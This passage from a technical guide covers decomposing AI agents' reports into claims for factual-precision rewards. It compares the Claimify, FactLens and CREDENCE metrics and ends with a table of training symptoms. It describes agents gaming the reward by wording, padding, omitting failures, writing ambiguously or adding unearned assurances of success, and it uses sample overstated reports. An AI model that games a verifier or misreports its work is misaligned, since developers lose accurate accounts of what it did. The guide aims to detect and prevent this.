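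Adding a checklist does not guarantee the right order. Suppose the checklist covers the file name, the scripts and the build, and the reward is the average of precision and recall against it. The overstated report gets two items right and contradicts the third, so it scores 0.67 on both measures. The over-hedged report settles only the file name, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.33, which also average 0.67. To put the over-hedged report ahead, the designer has to penalise a contradicted item more than a missing one.

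Testing on these three reports cannot show that a rule is too coarse, because even the single-claim rule perfectly separates the overstated report from the faithful one. Adding a fourth report that makes the same false claim about the scripts and also invents a deployment can show this. The fourth report should score below the overstated one, but the single-claim rule gives both 0.

### Comparing the claims with the report

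When either test fails, the designer needs to know what the decomposer did to the text. The designer can find out by comparing the claims with the report, without using the trajectory. This means checking whether the report states each claim, whether the claims omit or repeat anything, and whether each claim makes sense on its own. Researchers have developed measures for all four properties, but on encyclopedic, news and general text.

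Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, define three criteria for extracted claims. Entailment means that if the source text is true, the claim must be true. Coverage means the claims capture all the verifiable information in the text and leave out the rest. Decontextualization means a claim keeps the context it needs. They tested their method, Claimify, against three others on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Among the others, SAFE extends the FActScore prompt and adds context in a second step, while DnD splits and adds context in a single prompt.

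| Method | Claims | Claims entailed by the source | Verifiable details covered | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

No single column is enough to choose a rule. VeriScore's claims were almost all faithful to the text, but they missed over two-fifths of the verifiable details. SAFE made nearly twice as many claims as Claimify but covered no more of the verifiable details. Part of the surplus came from unverifiable details. SAFE's claims explicitly included 74% of these, compared with 11% for Claimify. GPT-4o did the splitting for every method and most of the judging, and the researchers were testing their own method on one dataset, so small differences between rows mean little.

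#### Does the report state each claim?

Entailment is the share of claims that follow from their source sentence and the surrounding text, so a decomposer cannot keep raising it by splitting claims further, as it can with DecompScore. Metropolitansky and Larson used a language model to judge whether each claim followed, and its answers differed from theirs on 5 of 80 claims.

Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactLens*, call the corresponding fault fabrication and include cases where the decomposer corrects an error. If a text calls Sydney the capital of Australia and the decomposer writes that Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, it has replaced a false claim with a true one. A decomposer that had seen the trajectory could do the same to an agent's report by changing "all three scripts" to "two scripts". In another of their examples, the decomposer turns a forecast of net sales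 that depends on a growth rate into a statement that the growth rate will occur. "The build will pass if you clear the cache" could lose its condition in the same way.

#### Is anything missing?

Coverage is easy to measure too loosely. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about the American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes. A decomposer that extracts only "numerous stars and stripes" captures a claim but loses both numbers. Their measure therefore lists each detail in a sentence, marks it as verifiable or not, and checks whether the extracted claims include it. For an agent's report, that list should contain hedges and exceptions as well as numbers and names.

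Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, use a check that needs less computation, called the entity preservation rate. It is the share of the names, dates and numbers in a sentence that appear in at least one claim, and ordinary programs can compute it. Tran and colleagues note that their version misses specialised names such as gene identifiers, so a designer would have to add patterns for file paths, branches and commits.

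When Claimify cannot resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. That is reasonable for fact-checking an answer, but if the results were used as a training reward, an agent could learn to write ambiguously about whatever had gone wrong. In agents' reports, an ambiguous claim should count as unresolved instead of being discarded.

#### Is anything repeated?

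Repetition distorts factual precision because the same fact is counted more than once. A report with two true claims and one false one has a precision of 0.67, but if the decomposer writes the false claim three times, precision falls to 0.40. Repeating a true claim raises precision. Mitra and colleagues found that redundancy made little difference to the accuracy of their verdicts, but they called a text false if any of its claims was false, and repetition hardly matters under that rule.

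Tran and colleagues detect repetition by converting each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and flagging pairs whose similarity is at least 0.92 out of 1. They found that two claims about the same person in different roles, one chairing a committee and the other approving a resolution, could score 0.94. "The agent fixed the third test" and "the agent fixed the fourth test" would probably score at least as high. A program can use such a threshold to find possible duplicates, but a separate check has to compare the objects and versions in the claims before merging them.

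#### Can each claim stand alone?

Simply asking a judge whether a claim has enough context works badly. Mitra and colleagues call this property sufficiency, and their language model's ratings of it correlated only 0.14 with human ratings, compared with 0.56 for redundancy and 0.43 for coverage.

Metropolitansky and Larson test whether a claim has enough context instead of relying on judgment. They write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence for each version separately, and compare the verdicts. The added context matters only if it changes the verdict. In their example, John Smith supports government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim leaves out the podcast and its subject, a search could find him opposing regulation of something else, and a verifier would wrongly reject the claim. But the claim that "the court" halted the Florida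 recount and helped secure Bush's presidency needs no added context, because only one court fits.

Restoring the context changed the verdict on between 11.5% and 13% of the claims from the four methods. Another 8% to 10% were supported both with and without the context, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. This second group would also mislead a developer who opens the evidence behind a verdict.

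The experiment suits agents' reports well because a log often contains several runs of the same command. Suppose a report states that all 48 tests pass after the final edit, and the rule shortens this to "all 48 tests pass". If every test passed before that edit but two failed after it, the earlier run supports the short claim even though the full claim is false. The rule should therefore have kept "after the final edit".

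The entity preservation rate would not always reveal such a loss. Tran and colleagues give the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline," which splits into one claim about the database and one about the website. The first claim keeps the time, so the rate is 100%, but the second claim does not show when the website failed.

### Why measures of atomicity are a poor guide

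A designer might also want to measure directly whether the claims are small enough. Metropolitansky and Larson choose not to because splitting has no clear endpoint. For example, the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags divides into one claim for each state, but further splitting could produce "California exists".

Mitra and colleagues measure atomicity, which they define as a single relation between one subject and one object. On a scale from 1 to 3, GPT-4o's claims scored 1.82 and Llama 3.1's scored 1.87, although both sets scored at least 2.85 for sufficiency and coverage. Many of the low scores came from claims with one subject and several objects. Trying to raise this score would push a designer towards one claim per file.

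Tran and colleagues use a grammatical test instead. Their atomicity violation rate is the share of claims that contain either two clauses that are joined by a conjunction and have their own subjects, or certain subordinate clauses. "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs" passes as one claim because "updated" has no subject of its own. They attribute most of the violations their check misses to sentences like this. "The tests pass now that I have changed the parser" would probably fail the check, and splitting it would separate the test result from the edit that preceded it.

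Tran and colleagues' results also show how a test can make a rule look better than it is. On a set of social-media sentences, an automatic repair step cut violations from 13.8% to 5.7% for the smallest model and from 3.6% to zero for another. They acknowledge that they built that set with the same splitting logic as the repair step. On 1,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had split, the repair changed the rates by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The people who write test reports for a splitting rule should therefore not know the rule.

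The main measure in *CREDENCE*, Semantic-F1, compares a decomposer's claims with a reference list by similarity of meaning. Several claims can match the same reference, so splitting more finely than the reference list doesn't lower the score, and the score hardly reflects claim size. When Tran and colleagues allowed each reference only one match, Gemini Flash's score on 100 Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.87 to 0.57. A designer who compares claims with a human list should report the number of claims beside any such score.

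### What to log during training

The tests so far use reports that people wrote or selected. Once training starts, the agent's writing changes in response to the reward, and a rule that worked on the old reports may fail on the new ones. Three quantities are worth logging at regular intervals: claims per report, claims per event, and the share of claims that are filler. The first two are connected:

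$$\frac{\text{claims}}{\text{report}} = \frac{\text{events}}{\text{report}} \times \frac{\text{claims}}{\text{event}}$$

A separate model with a fixed prompt should count the events, since the decomposer under test may be the source of the problem.

These numbers are informative only if the amount of work stays the same, because an agent that does more has more to report. One way to ensure this is to keep a set of finished trajectories and have each new version of the agent write the closing report for them. The designer should also rerun the decomposer on a batch of old reports. If their claim counts change, the change comes from the decomposer, not the agent.

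Suppose reports on these saved trajectories initially average six claims about four events, with one false claim, so precision is 0.83. Later the reports average twelve claims, still with one false, and precision rises to 0.92. The agent has not become more honest, and the designer can see this by also logging the number of false claims.

If the twelve claims are still about four events, claims per event have doubled from 1.5 to 3. The agent is wording its reports so that the rule splits them into more claims, and repeating the rewording test on the new reports should confirm this. If the twelve claims cover eight events, the agent is mentioning more of what it did. The additions could be useful disclosure, such as a skipped test, or padding, such as a list of the files it opened. The share of claims that are filler distinguishes disclosure from padding. Amatya and colleagues found that automatic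 judges tend to overcount filler, so changes in this share are more reliable than the share itself, and someone should read a sample of the claims.

A fall in claims per report can be just as bad. If events per report fall, the agent may be leaving out failures or replacing several specific statements with "everything works". If claims per event fall, it may have stopped stating separate results, such as whether the tests passed after an edit. A shorter report is an improvement only if the lost claims were filler and the report still covers the important items in the developer's request.

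Training the decomposer can also change the number of claims. Magomere and colleagues saw a drift towards larger claims under a verifier-only reward, but not once they added supervised training and a reward for well-formed claims. A designer should therefore freeze the decomposer or, if it also learns, log how many claims it produces.

An agent may also learn to exploit the verifier without changing any of these counts. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that predicts what tools will return learned to add assurances of success. A judge model gave it higher scores, but its predictions did not become more accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector could teach agents to evade it. So a second verifier that plays no part in the reward should check a sample of the reports, and a widening gap between the two verifiers' scores is a reason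 to stop training.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Joined and divided versions give different numbers of claims | The rule splits at punctuation | Split by event and merge repeated statements |
| An overstated report scores almost as high as a faithful one | Claims are too fine | Keep an action with its result, keep set claims whole, and give each event one verdict |
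| A slightly false report and a mostly invented one get the same score | Claims are too coarse | Split where the parts rest on different evidence |
| An over-hedged report scores as high as a faithful one | The reward ignores omissions | Leave claim size alone and add items from the developer's request |
| Restoring context changes the verdict | The decomposer drops qualifiers | Keep the stated time, version and condition in each claim |
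| Claims per event rise while the work stays the same | The agent is writing for the rule | Merge claims within an event before scoring |
| Claims per report and the share of filler rise together | The agent is padding | Score only claims that bear on the request |
| Events per report fall while the work stays the same | The agent is omitting or bundling | Check "done" and similar claims against each requested item |
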